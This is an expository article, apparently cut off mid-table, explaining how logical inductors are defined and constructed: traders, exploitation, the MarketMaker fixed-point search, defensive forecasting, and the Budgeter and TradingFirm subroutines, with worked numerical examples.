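# Constructing logical inductors and their computational cost

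## What a logical inductor has to achieve

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day, while a separate, slower process searches for proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed the idea and proved that a computer program can carry it out. The paper treats the probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet. Very roughly, a procedure counts as a logical inductor if no fast betting program can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount.

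### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

The 87,653rd decimal digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so anyone with a computer or enough patience can work out whether it is a 7 without observing anything about the world. Someone who has to bet before doing the calculation would sensibly put the probability at about one in ten.

That answer violates probability theory, which requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then the claim is a theorem, and every sentence implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". So a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation shows that the claim must have probability 0. Only a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs can meet this requirement. Philosophers call this impossible condition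 logical omniscience.

In a 1967 paper, Hacking took up the statistician Leonard Savage's version of this old complaint. In Savage's example, a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

No computable function can assign the right probabilities to all sentences of arithmetic once and for all. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves this for functions that give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) and that add up the probabilities of sentences which provably exclude each other. If such a function were computable, a program could go through the sentences one by one and choose "true" or "false" for each, always keeping the joint probability of its choices positive. These choices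 would give a consistent verdict on every sentence, in agreement with the axioms, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce one.

A limit-computable function of this kind can exist: a computable sequence of guesses approaches it, but no computation can tell when the guesses are close. Mercier and colleagues find this wholly unsatisfying, since a guess at a finite stage may be arbitrarily bad. Their objection is reasonable, because a procedure could assign 0 to every sentence and change each theorem's value to 1 only when its proof turned up. It would be right about all theorems in the limit but useless before a proof was found. A useful specification must therefore constrain the guesses at finite stages, and stating those constraints requires some vocabulary.

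### Proofs, plausible worlds and prices

Proofs arrive through a *deductive process*, a computable list of sentences that is finite on each day and grows over time. In the standard example, the list on day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The process is given as an input, and the prices are supposed to predict which sentences it will list.

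A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that makes everything on that day's list true and respects propositional logic. For example, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are, and "not A" is true exactly when A is false. If A and B are unrelated sentences and the list has no bearing on them yet, all four ways of assigning them truth values occur in plausible worlds. On the day the list gains "A or B", the worlds that make both false are no longer plausible, which leaves three combinations.

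This test is deliberately shallow. It treats an equation such as "1 + 1 = 2", or a statement that begins "for every x", as a single unit without inner structure. A world in which 1 + 1 = 2 is false therefore stays plausible until the equation appears on the list or follows from the list by propositional logic alone. Because the test is shallow, a computer can carry it out. Given finitely many sentences, it can try every combination of truth values and discard the ones that contradict the day's list, but no computer can tell in general whether an assignment agrees with everything provable in arithmetic.

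The *price* of a sentence on a given day is a rational number from 0 to 1, read as a probability. A share in the sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell shares that day at 75 cents each. The whole price history is like a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, where the procedure fills column n on day n. So far the only condition on the prices is that a program can compute them.

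### Traders and their strategies

A *trader* is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. A *trading strategy* is a finite list of sentences, each with a formula that takes in prices and returns the number of shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. A trader may sell shares it does not own, but it then owes a dollar per share if the sentence is true. Once the day's prices are set, the formulas determine how many shares the trader buys or sells, and it pays or collects the cash.

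This example of one day's trade is adapted from Garrabrant and colleagues. The price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.90, the price of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" is 0.05, and the price of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is 0.98. A trader buys 4 shares of the first sentence and sells 3 of the second and 1 of the third. It pays 3.60 dollars and takes in 0.15 and 0.98, so the trade costs 2.47 dollars. In a world where 1 + 1 = 2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader's shares are worth 4 − 1 = 3 dollars, a profit of 0.53 dollars. If the conjecture is false in that world, the profit is 1.53 dollars.

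The formulas may draw on six ingredients:

- the price of any sentence on the current day or an earlier one
- rational constants
- addition
- multiplication
- the maximum of two quantities
- the safe reciprocal 1/max(1, x), whose denominator never falls below 1

Other operations can be built from these. Multiplication by −1 gives subtraction, the minimum of x and y is −max(−x, −y), and the absolute value of x is max(x, −x). Division works too, provided the divisor stays above some fixed positive number. As an example of a formula that uses prices, suppose a is the price of one sentence on day 6 and b is the price of another on day 7. Then max(0, a − b) is 0.3 if a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, and it is 0 whenever b is higher than a.

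No formula of this kind can express "buy one share if the price is below 0.50, otherwise buy none", because every part of the formula must be continuous. Without this restriction, suitable prices might not exist. A trader can still approximate the rule as closely as it likes. For example, it can buy a full share at any price up to 0.49, nothing from 0.50 upwards, and a fraction that falls steadily from one to zero in between.

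The trader's computing time is also limited. A trader is *efficiently computable* if it writes down its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 10. The trader can therefore take longer on later days, and the polynomial can be arbitrarily large, but it must be the same for every day. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for convenience. Stricter limits on the traders would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) state in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that the choice is not crucial to the definition. The time limit applies only to the traders. The procedure that sets the prices must be computable, but it may take as long as it needs.

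### What counts as exploiting the prices

Add up everything a trader has bought, sold, paid and received up to day n. In any one world the total has a definite value in dollars, since each share is worth either 1 or 0 there. Now collect these values over all days, using for each day n all the worlds that are plausible on day n:

{ value in W of all trades up to day n : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W plausible on day n }

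The trader *exploits* the prices if this set is bounded below and unbounded above, meaning that the trader never risks losing more than some fixed amount, but there is no limit to what it could gain.

Suppose a sentence A has a price of 0.5 every day and its negation has a price of 0.3. One share of each costs 0.8 dollars in total. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the pair pays 1 dollar whether or not A is ever proved. A trader that buys one pair every day has a net worth of 0.2n dollars after n days in every plausible world. This net worth is never negative and grows without limit, so the trader exploits these prices.

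That trader would lose money if the two prices later rose to a total above 1. A better trader buys 1 − p − q shares of each sentence, where p and q are the day's prices of A and "not A". At prices of 0.5 and 0.3, it buys a fifth of a share of each and gains 4 cents. If p + q exceeds 1, the number is negative and the trader sells. Either way, its gain for the day is (1 − p − q)², which cannot be negative. Its total profit stays bounded only if these squares have a finite sum over all days, which requires p + q to tend to 1. Most results about logical inductors follow this pattern, in which some simple trader could make unlimited profit if a defect in the prices persisted.

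A trader's profit can depend on what has been proved. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a trader that buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day at a constant 50 cents. Until the equation appears on the list, it is false in some plausible worlds, and after 100 days without a proof the trader could be down 50 dollars. Once the equation appears, those worlds are no longer plausible. From then on the trader gains 50 cents each day in every plausible world. Because these gains keep growing and its worst possible loss was finite, the trader exploits the market.

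A trader's holdings can gain value even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B by itself, and a trader spends 5 dollars on 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, a net gain of at least 5, even though neither A nor B is ever settled. The definition therefore values holdings in every plausible world instead of waiting for sentences to be settled.

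A trader with unbounded gains does not exploit the market if its losses are also unbounded. For example, a trader that buys a share of some undecidable sentence every day at a price of 0.5 dollars is worth 0.5n dollars after n days in the worlds where the sentence is true, and minus 0.5n dollars in the others.

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which a trader makes money on every deal it completes and still fails. In their example, the price of an undecidable sentence swings forever between 0.40 and 0.60. The trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on.

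| Shares in the batch | Cost at 0.40 | Worst case while holding them | Total profit after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4 | −$4 | $2 |
| 100 | $40 | −$38 | $22 |
| 1,000 | $400 | −$378 | $222 |
| 10,000 | $4,000 | −$3,778 | $2,222 |

The right-hand column grows without limit. So do the possible losses in the column before it, because while the trader holds a batch there are plausible worlds in which the sentence is false and the shares are worthless. Since its possible losses are unbounded, this trader does not exploit the prices. A more cautious trader can exploit them by never holding more than one share. It earns 20 cents on each swing and never stands to lose more than 40 cents.

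### The criterion

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the prices. A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion relative to a given deductive process. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, suggests that a program that must decide how to treat another program can consult the price of "the other one cooperates" while the search for a proof is still running.

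The logical induction criterion weakens an older standard. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that a person who breaks them is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. That standard is unattainable in mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the other party does not can construct a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bets but restrict the bookmaker, who has to work in polynomial time and has to win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

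The criterion concerns the long run and gives no guarantee for any particular day. A market could price a sentence at 0.5 and its negation at 0.3 for a million days, letting the formula trader earn 40,000 dollars, and still satisfy the criterion. More generally, a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days.

The price a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges, though possibly very slowly. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. The prices also reflect patterns before those patterns are proved. If an efficient program prints one theorem per day, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long its proof. For digits of pi so remote that no efficient method can predict them, the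 price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 1/10, even though probability theory ruled out that answer. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They aimed at only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and derived ten more from those, but efficiency is among the properties they did not get.

The logical induction criterion is a test on a finished sequence of prices, and many different procedures for producing prices could pass it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that at least one does for every deductive process by constructing one, called LIA (for "logical induction algorithm"). LIA merges all efficiently computable traders into a single trader and then, each day, searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Convergence, coherence and the learning of patterns follow from the criterion, so they hold for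 every logical inductor, but another algorithm might meet the criterion with a different running time from LIA's.

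## Finding prices that one known trader cannot beat

LIA computes each day's prices with a subroutine called MarketMaker, which only has to handle a single, combined trader. MarketMaker takes the day number, the trader's formulas for that day, and all earlier prices. It outputs a finite list of prices, one for each sentence the trader might buy or sell. Every other sentence gets a price of 0.

Prices and trades depend on each other. MarketMaker needs the trades to choose the prices, but the trader's formulas take the day's prices as input. Raising the price of one sentence may make the trader sell it and buy a second one, and then the price of the second must change too. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem with a fixed point, here a list of prices that a certain adjustment rule leaves unchanged.

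### The price-adjustment rule

The rule raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. Let v be the current price of a sentence, and let t be the number of shares of it that the trader would buy at the current prices (a negative t is a sale). The adjusted price is

max(0, min(1, v + t))

The formula adds the number of shares to the price, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that adding shares to prices is odd, but only the direction of the change matters for the proof.

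The trader from the previous section buys 1 − p − q shares each of A and "not A", where p and q are their prices. At prices of 0.5 and 0.3 it buys 0.2 shares of each, so the rule moves the prices to 0.7 and 0.5. These add up to 1.2, so the trader now sells 0.2 shares of each, and the rule moves the prices back to 0.5 and 0.3. Applying the rule repeatedly would alternate between these two pairs of prices forever. But any two prices that add up to 1, such as 0.6 and 0.4, are a fixed point, because the trader makes no trades and the rule leaves the prices unchanged.

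Such a point always exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, maps at least one point to itself. With a single sentence, the adjusted price cannot be lower than 0 at a price of 0, or higher than 1 at a price of 1. If the adjusted price varies continuously in between, it must equal the original price somewhere. With k sentences, a list of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. The theorem applies because the cut-offs keep the adjusted prices inside the cube and the rule is continuous, as the trader's formulas are.

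### Why the trader cannot gain at a fixed point

At a fixed point, v = max(0, min(1, v + t)) for every sentence. If the trader buys, then v + t is greater than v, and the rule can return v only by capping the sum at 1, so the price is 1. If the trader sells, the price is 0 by the same reasoning. The trader must therefore abstain at any price strictly between 0 and 1.

The trader's gain on a sentence is t × (w − v), where w is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A share that costs 1 dollar pays at most 1 dollar, so buying it cannot make money. Selling a share for nothing cannot make money either, because the seller may have to pay out a dollar. The gain on every sentence is therefore zero or negative, and so is the total. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result the Fixed Point Lemma. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) describes the fixed point as the trader's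 "fair prices", at which it mostly does not bet.

The proof works for any assignment of true and false, even one that makes both A and "not A" true. MarketMaker therefore does not use the deductive process, and proofs affect its prices only through the trader. For example, if the trader's strategy includes buying every sentence on the day's list of proved sentences, those purchases push the prices of theorems towards 1.

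### From exact prices to a search

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, which may be irrational. For example, a trader that buys 0.5 − p² shares at price p abstains only when p is the square root of one half, about 0.7071. It trades at every rational price, and it profits if it bought and the sentence is true, or if it sold and the sentence is false.

On day n, MarketMaker therefore accepts any prices at which the trader would gain at most 2^-n dollars in every world. Suitable rational prices always exist. The trader's largest gain across all worlds varies continuously with the prices and is at most 0 at the fixed point, so it stays below 2^-n throughout some small region around that point. Every such region contains rational prices.

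MarketMaker finds these prices by brute force. It goes through an enumeration of all lists of rational prices and returns the first that passes the test. To test a list, it puts the prices into the trader's formulas and calculates the gain in each world. There are infinitely many worlds, but the gain depends only on the truth values of the traded sentences, so k sentences give 2^k cases to check. Brouwer's theorem proves that the search will end, but MarketMaker doesn't use it to compute the prices, and it doesn't limit how many candidates the search must try. A later section counts them.

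The tolerances add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, so after any number of days the trader's total gain is less than 1 dollar in every world. It may lose any amount. Because its total gain is bounded, the trader does not exploit the prices, whatever the deductive process later proves. A constant tolerance of 1/8 would not be enough, because small daily gains could then add up without limit.

### A trader that values a share at 80 cents

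Suppose a trader deals in a single sentence and buys 0.8 − p shares at price p. It buys when the price is below 0.8 and sells when the price is above 0.8. The adjustment rule turns every price p into p + (0.8 − p) = 0.8, so 0.8 is the only fixed point.

If p is below 0.8, the trader's largest possible gain is (1 − p)(0.8 − p), which it makes if the sentence is true. If p is above 0.8, its largest possible gain is p(p − 0.8), which it makes if the sentence is false. On day 3 the tolerance is 12.5 cents. At a price of 0.5 the trader buys 0.3 shares and could gain 15 cents, so MarketMaker rejects that price. At 0.6 the trader buys 0.2 shares and could gain 8 cents, so MarketMaker accepts that price. Setting each formula equal to the tolerance gives the ends of the accepted range, which runs from about 0.533 to 0.934 on day 3 and from about 0.795 to 0.801 on day 10.

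Which price comes out depends on the order of the search. If MarketMaker tries 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, with ever larger denominators, it produces these prices:

| Day | Tolerance | Accepted prices (approximate) | First fraction that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.186 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.533 to 0.934 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.697 to 0.837 | 3/4 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 0.767 to 0.810 | 4/5 |
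| 10 | 1/1024 | 0.795 to 0.801 | 4/5 |

The price does not change on days 2, 4 and 6. From day 7 on it is exactly 0.8, and the trader stops trading. By then the trader is about 11 cents ahead if the sentence is true and 15 cents ahead if it is false. It profits either way because it sold at a dollar in the first two days and bought most of the shares back for less. The logical induction criterion permits this because the profit stops growing.

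The table also shows a slip by Fletcher, who states that with approximate prices the trader buys only above 1 − 2^-n and sells only below 2^-n. On day 3 the threshold for buying would be 7/8, but the trader buys at 2/3. MarketMaker limits the trader's possible gain, and a small enough trade at a middling price stays within that limit.

If a second trader buys one share at any price, the two traders together buy 1.8 − p shares. This total is positive at every price from 0 to 1, so their purchases drive the price to 1. At that price the pair pays 80 cents for 0.8 shares and cannot gain.

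This protection works only against the two traders combined. At a price of 1, the first trader sells 0.2 shares every day. It loses nothing if the sentence is true and gains 20 cents a day if the sentence is false. If the sentence is never proved, the first trader's possible gains grow forever while its losses stay at zero, so it exploits the prices. In the sum, these gains are outweighed by the second trader's losses of a dollar a day in the same worlds. Before adding traders together, LIA therefore has to limit how much each of them can lose.

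### Why trades have to be continuous

The proof of the Fixed Point Lemma used the continuity of the trader's formulas only once, to apply Brouwer's theorem. Without continuity, the lemma is false. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Arithmetic can express such a sentence because the market is a computer program and a technique of Gödel's lets a sentence refer to itself.

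Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price is below 0.50, and a trader could buy one share of it at any price below 0.50 and sell one share at any other price. At a price of 0.30, the sentence is true and the trader gains 70 cents. At 0.60, it is false and the trader gains 60 cents. The trader gains at least 50 cents at every price. The adjustment rule has no fixed point here because it moves every price below 0.50 to 1 and every other price to 0.

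A continuous approximation of this strategy avoids the problem. For example, the trader could buy one share at any price up to 0.49, sell one share at any price from 0.51 upwards, and move steadily from buying to selling in between. At exactly 0.50 it does nothing, so MarketMaker can choose that price. The sentence is then false, but the trader gains nothing because it holds no shares. If MarketMaker only approximates this price on day 10, the result must be within about 0.00002 of 0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can read prices. For each strategy, a small enough change in prices makes no noticeable difference to the trades.

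The same idea explains how logical inductors treat paradoxical sentences in general. Suppose each day brings a new sentence that is true exactly when its price that day is below 0.80. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the day's sentence tends to 0.80. The price ends up so close that no efficient trader can profit by predicting which side it will fall on. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you are, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, to give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. If you are confident that the claim is true, it is false, and if you are confident that it is false, it is true, so your probability is pushed towards 80 percent from both sides.

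### Defensive forecasting

Defensive forecasting, a method from statistics, is a forerunner of MarketMaker. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game about a series of yes-or-no events, such as whether it rains each day. A player called Skeptic first announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of shares in "rain" that Skeptic will buy at price p. Forecaster then announces a probability p. Finally, it either rains (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p) × (y − p).

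Forecaster can make sure that this capital never grows. If S(p) is 0 for some p, Forecaster announces that p. If S is always positive, Forecaster announces 1, and if S is always negative, Forecaster announces 0. These are the only cases, because a continuous function that is never zero cannot change sign. This is the Fixed Point Lemma for one sentence, with the same proof in simpler form.

Vovk and colleagues use this result to produce good forecasts. They start from a betting strategy that would make Skeptic rich if the forecasts had a certain fault, such as rain on far more than 70 percent of the days with a forecast near 70 percent. Forecasts that stop Skeptic from getting rich cannot have that fault in the long run, whatever the weather does. In a test on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, these defensive forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's classical rule, which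 follows the share of heads so far. The test then continued with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly after the switch to zeros. They rose after the switch to ones, but lingered for a while around one half.

For a single event, repeated halving can replace brute-force search. The survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a short procedure called anticorrelation search. It checks whether 1 or 0 will do as the forecast, and if not, it repeatedly halves the interval in which S must cross zero. For the trader that buys 0.8 − p shares, it tries 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.8125 and so on, and ten steps bring it within a thousandth of 0.8. This method fails with several sentences, because a trade in one sentence may depend on the prices of all the others and no half of the cube can safely be discarded. A later section explains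 how hard the search then becomes.

The statistician Philip Dawid had described a forerunner of the self-referential sentence, a sequence in which the event happens exactly when its forecast is below one half. No forecaster can predict this sequence without systematic error. Vovk and colleagues show that defensive forecasts tend to one half on it. The error remains, but an observer who can read the forecasts only with finite precision cannot detect it.

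Forecasters can also cope with abrupt bettors by choosing their forecasts at random. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, compare forecasts without randomness, which come from fixed points, with random forecasts, which come from von Neumann's minimax theorem about two-player games. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, says that a tiny amount of randomness is enough. For example, if Forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.501, a bettor who switches from buying to selling at 0.50 gains an average of only a tenth of a cent, whether or not it rains.

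Randomizing the price works only if the outcome does not depend on the coin toss. Foster and Hart point out that an opponent who learns the random choice before the outcome is settled can pick outcomes that ruin the forecasts. Sentences about a market's own prices create this situation. The sentence that is true when its price is below 0.50 would be true whenever the coin gave 0.499 and false whenever it gave 0.501, and the abrupt trader would gain 50.1 cents each time. A market that must price such sentences cannot rely on randomness, so it needs continuous traders.

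### What the 2016 construction adds

The mathematics behind MarketMaker was thus largely available before 2016. Vovk credits the continuous version of defensive forecasting to Leonid Levin's 1976 paper on tests of randomness and reproduces Levin's proof. That proof covers events with many possible outcomes and relies on a close relative of Brouwer's theorem. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Takemura with a game-theoretic version of the result in 2004, and *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* covers forecasts that are vectors instead of single numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues do not mention this work in their survey of related research. They compare their approach to a 2012 learning algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, which also uses a prediction market.

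Their main addition is to apply the method to logic. In defensive forecasting, each round ends with an outcome that settles the bets. A bet on a mathematical sentence may stay open for any length of time, or forever if the sentence is undecidable. MarketMaker can handle such bets because it limits the trader's gain in every world, whichever one is real. The set of sentences can also change from day to day. The trader that LIA gives to MarketMaker is also broader, since it contains every polynomial-time strategy and not just a test for one particular fault. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) later applied a similar approach to gamblers who bet on entire infinite sequences of observations.

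### Markets that move after the trader

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) also builds a market from a trader's code, but for an ordinary asset whose price goes up and down. The trader is any program that reads the price history and returns an exact number of shares to hold. The market runs this program to find the trader's next position, then moves the price by a constant percentage against it. Suppose the price starts at 100 and moves by 10 percent each time. A trader that holds one share in the first period, bets on a fall with one share in the second and then stops faces prices of 100, 90, 99 and 108.9. It loses 10 and then 9. Every trade in this market loses money, whereas MarketMaker only keeps the trader's gains small.

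Svozil's market can do more than MarketMaker because it moves after the trader. The trader chooses its position from past prices alone, and the market then chooses the price change that determines the profit. There is no circularity, so the trader's program does not have to be continuous. MarketMaker, by contrast, cannot control whether a share pays, because that depends on arithmetic, and the trader's order depends on the price that MarketMaker is choosing.

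Svozil also considers a trader and a market that each try to respond perfectly to the other's current move. The trader tries to take the side that gains, and the market tries to move against the trader. If the trader must hold exactly one share or be exactly one share short, no combination of moves satisfies both. The abrupt trader at 0.50 causes the same problem for MarketMaker. Continuous formulas remove the problem because a trader that goes from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

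Svozil's result requires that the program output its position exactly. If it outputs only better and better approximations, no general method can tell a very small position from zero. Svozil constructs a trader of this kind that gains in at least one period on every computable price path with moves of the given size, although for each such trader there is some path on which its total gain never becomes positive. MarketMaker avoids the problem because a trader's formulas turn rational prices into exact fractions, and a computer can always decide whether a fraction exceeds 2^-n.

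Each of Svozil's markets defeats one trader. Another trader that knows the market's program can predict its every move and profit, but we can then build another market that defeats that trader. A logical inductor has to produce a single sequence of prices that no efficient trader can beat.

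## Combining every efficient trader into one

MarketMaker finds prices that one known trader cannot beat. A logical inductor has to withstand every efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many of them. LIA therefore adds them all up into one combined trader and gives that trader to MarketMaker.

Simply adding traders together fails even with two, because MarketMaker only limits their combined gains. A reckless trader's losses can offset a clever trader's gains, as with the pair at the end of the MarketMaker example.

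LIA must combine the efficient traders into one trader so that if any of them makes unlimited gains at bounded risk, the combined trader does too. It does this with two subroutines. Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose, and TradingFirm goes through a list of all efficient traders and adds up the budgeted versions.

### Listing the efficient traders

No general method can identify which programs run in polynomial time, so the list can't be made by going through all programs and keeping those that do. For example, a program could simulate some other computation for n steps on day n and, if that computation has finished by then, run for 2^n more steps. This program runs in polynomial time only if the other computation never finishes, so a method that could classify such programs would solve the halting problem.

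Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the classification with a standard trick. They list all pairs of a program M and a polynomial f with whole-number coefficients, and define a trader for each pair. On day n, the trader runs M on the input n for at most f(n) steps. If M finishes within that limit and outputs a valid trading strategy, the trader uses that strategy. Otherwise, it makes no trades that day.

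Every trader on this list is efficient, because its clock stops it after polynomially many steps. Every efficient trader is also on the list, because its running time is by definition below some polynomial, and the clock never interrupts it when it is paired with that polynomial. The list therefore contains exactly the efficient traders, and building it doesn't require deciding which programs are efficient.

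Suppose a program takes exactly 5n³ + 10 steps on day n. It always finishes in time when paired with the polynomial 6n³ + 10. When paired with 1000n², it finishes in time on each of the first 199 days and is late from day 200 on, so this pair produces a trader that stops trading after day 199. This different trader is also efficient and belongs on the list. The full trader appears once for every polynomial that is large enough, and these repetitions do no harm.

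*Probabilistic vs deterministic gamblers*, a 2021 paper on betting against sequences of coin tosses, limits how long each strategy can take to name its bet, for the same purpose. Without a limit, the program for a strategy may run forever on some inputs, and then any sum that includes it runs forever too. If the limit is long enough on all but finitely many inputs, the strategy still gets rich on the same sequences. To cover every computable strategy, however, the limit would have to outgrow the running time of every program that always finishes, and no computable function grows that fast. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by admitting only polynomial-time traders, since a program can easily list all polynomials.

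### Giving each trader a budget

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and scales down the trader's orders so that it can never lose more than b. On day n it looks at every plausible world W and works out two amounts:

- c(W), the money the trader has left in W, which is b plus the value in W of all its earlier trades
- l(W), the amount the trader would lose in W on today's trade

Budgeter then multiplies the whole trade by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

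1 / max(1, l(W)/c(W))

Suppose the budget is 1 dollar. In one plausible world, the trader has lost 0.60 dollars so far and could lose 0.80 today. It has 0.40 left, so the ratio of today's possible loss to the remaining budget is 2 and the factor is 1/2. In a second plausible world, it has gained 0.50 and could lose 0.30 today. It has 1.50 left, so the ratio is 0.2 and the factor is 1. Budgeter uses the smaller factor and halves every order. The trader could then lose 0.40 in the first world, which is exactly what remains of its budget, and 0.15 in the second.

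Budgeter also tracks what the trader would have lost without a budget. If that loss reaches b in some world that is plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all the trader's orders from the next day on. In the example, the original trades would have brought the loss to 1.40 dollars in the first world, so the trader never trades again. This happens after every reduction, because Budgeter reduces a trade only if the full trade would overspend. A budgeted trader therefore copies the original until the day the original would use up the budget, makes a trade that fits the budget that day, and then stops permanently.

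Fletcher describes Budgeter as limiting a trader's possible losses without affecting its possible wins, but the wins are unaffected only if the trader stays within the budget. If a trader overspends on day 10 and would have made a large profit from day 11 on, the budgeted version misses that profit.

The scaled orders must still be formulas that MarketMaker can handle. On day n, c(W) is a known positive number, since it depends only on earlier prices and Budgeter has already stopped any trader with nothing left. The loss l(W) is a formula in today's prices. The rest of the calculation uses only a minimum and the safe reciprocal 1/max(1, x), both of which are allowed in trading strategies. As with MarketMaker, only the truth values of the traded sentences matter, so Budgeter has finitely many cases to check.

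Budgeter is the only LIA subroutine that consults the deductive process, which it needs to determine which worlds are plausible. The earlier trader buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day at 50 cents. If the proof arrives on day 101, the trader could have lost 50 dollars by then. If its budget is 50 dollars or less, Budgeter has already stopped it. If its budget is 51 dollars, it is still trading on day 101, and from then on the sentence is true in every plausible world. Its purchases can no longer lose money, so Budgeter never restrains it again. The trader keeps buying as long as the price stays below 1 dollar, and MarketMaker has to take its orders into account.

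Garrabrant and colleagues prove three properties of Budgeter:

1. If a trader's losses stay below b in every plausible world up to and including today, Budgeter leaves today's trade unchanged. In that case l(W) is less than c(W) in every plausible world, so every factor is 1.
2. A trader with budget b never loses more than b in any plausible world. On the day of a reduction, the factor is at most c(W)/l(W) in any world where the trade loses money, so the loss there is at most c(W), which is all the money that was left.
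3. If a trader exploits the prices, then it still does so with some budget. An exploiting trader has bounded losses, so some whole number b exceeds them all. With that budget, by the first property, Budgeter never changes any of its trades.

No program can work out in general how large a budget a given trader will need. TradingFirm therefore includes each trader once for every whole-dollar budget, starting at $1.

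### The weighted sum

TradingFirm numbers the traders on the list 1, 2, 3, … and gives the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^-(k+b). Its own trade on day n is

the sum over all k and b of 2^-(k+b) × (trader k's order on day n, scaled by Budgeter to budget b)

The first few weights are:

| | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | All budgets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
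| Trader 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Trader 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

The weights add up to 1, but the sum has infinitely many terms, and TradingFirm has to output a finite formula. It limits the number of traders by keeping trader k from trading before day k, so only the first n traders take part on day n. Each trader misses only finitely many days, which changes its total by at most a fixed amount, so a trader that could exploit the prices still can.

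To deal with the infinitely many budgets, TradingFirm computes a whole number C that is larger than anything the first n traders could have lost so far at any prices. It calculates C from their formulas, using the rules that a price is at most 1, a sum is at most the sum of the bounds on its parts, and similar rules for the other operations. For example, these rules give a bound of 3 shares on the size of 1 − p − q. The true maximum is 1, but any upper bound is enough.

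Budgets above C make no difference, so all copies of a trader with those budgets place the same order, and TradingFirm merges them into a single term. If C is 3, for example, trader 1 appears with budgets of 1, 2 and 3 dollars at weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and once more with no budget limit at weight 1/16. The weights add up to 1/2, which is trader 1's total weight across all budgets.

### The two traders again

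A miniature TradingFirm shows how budgets solve the problem from the start of this section. Let trader 1 be the one that buys 0.8 − p shares at price p, and let trader 2 be the one that buys a share at any price. Suppose that nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence, and that MarketMaker finds exact fixed points. The prices are then:

| Day | Price | What trader 2 could have lost by the end of the day without a budget | Copies of trader 2 that trade |
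|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | $0 | none yet |
| 2 | 1.000 | $1.00 | all |
| 3 | 1.000 | $2.00 | budgets from $2 up |
| 4 | 0.925 | $2.93 | budgets from $3 up |
| 5 | 0.868 | $3.79 | budgets from $3 up |
| 6 | 0.839 | $4.63 | budgets from $4 up |
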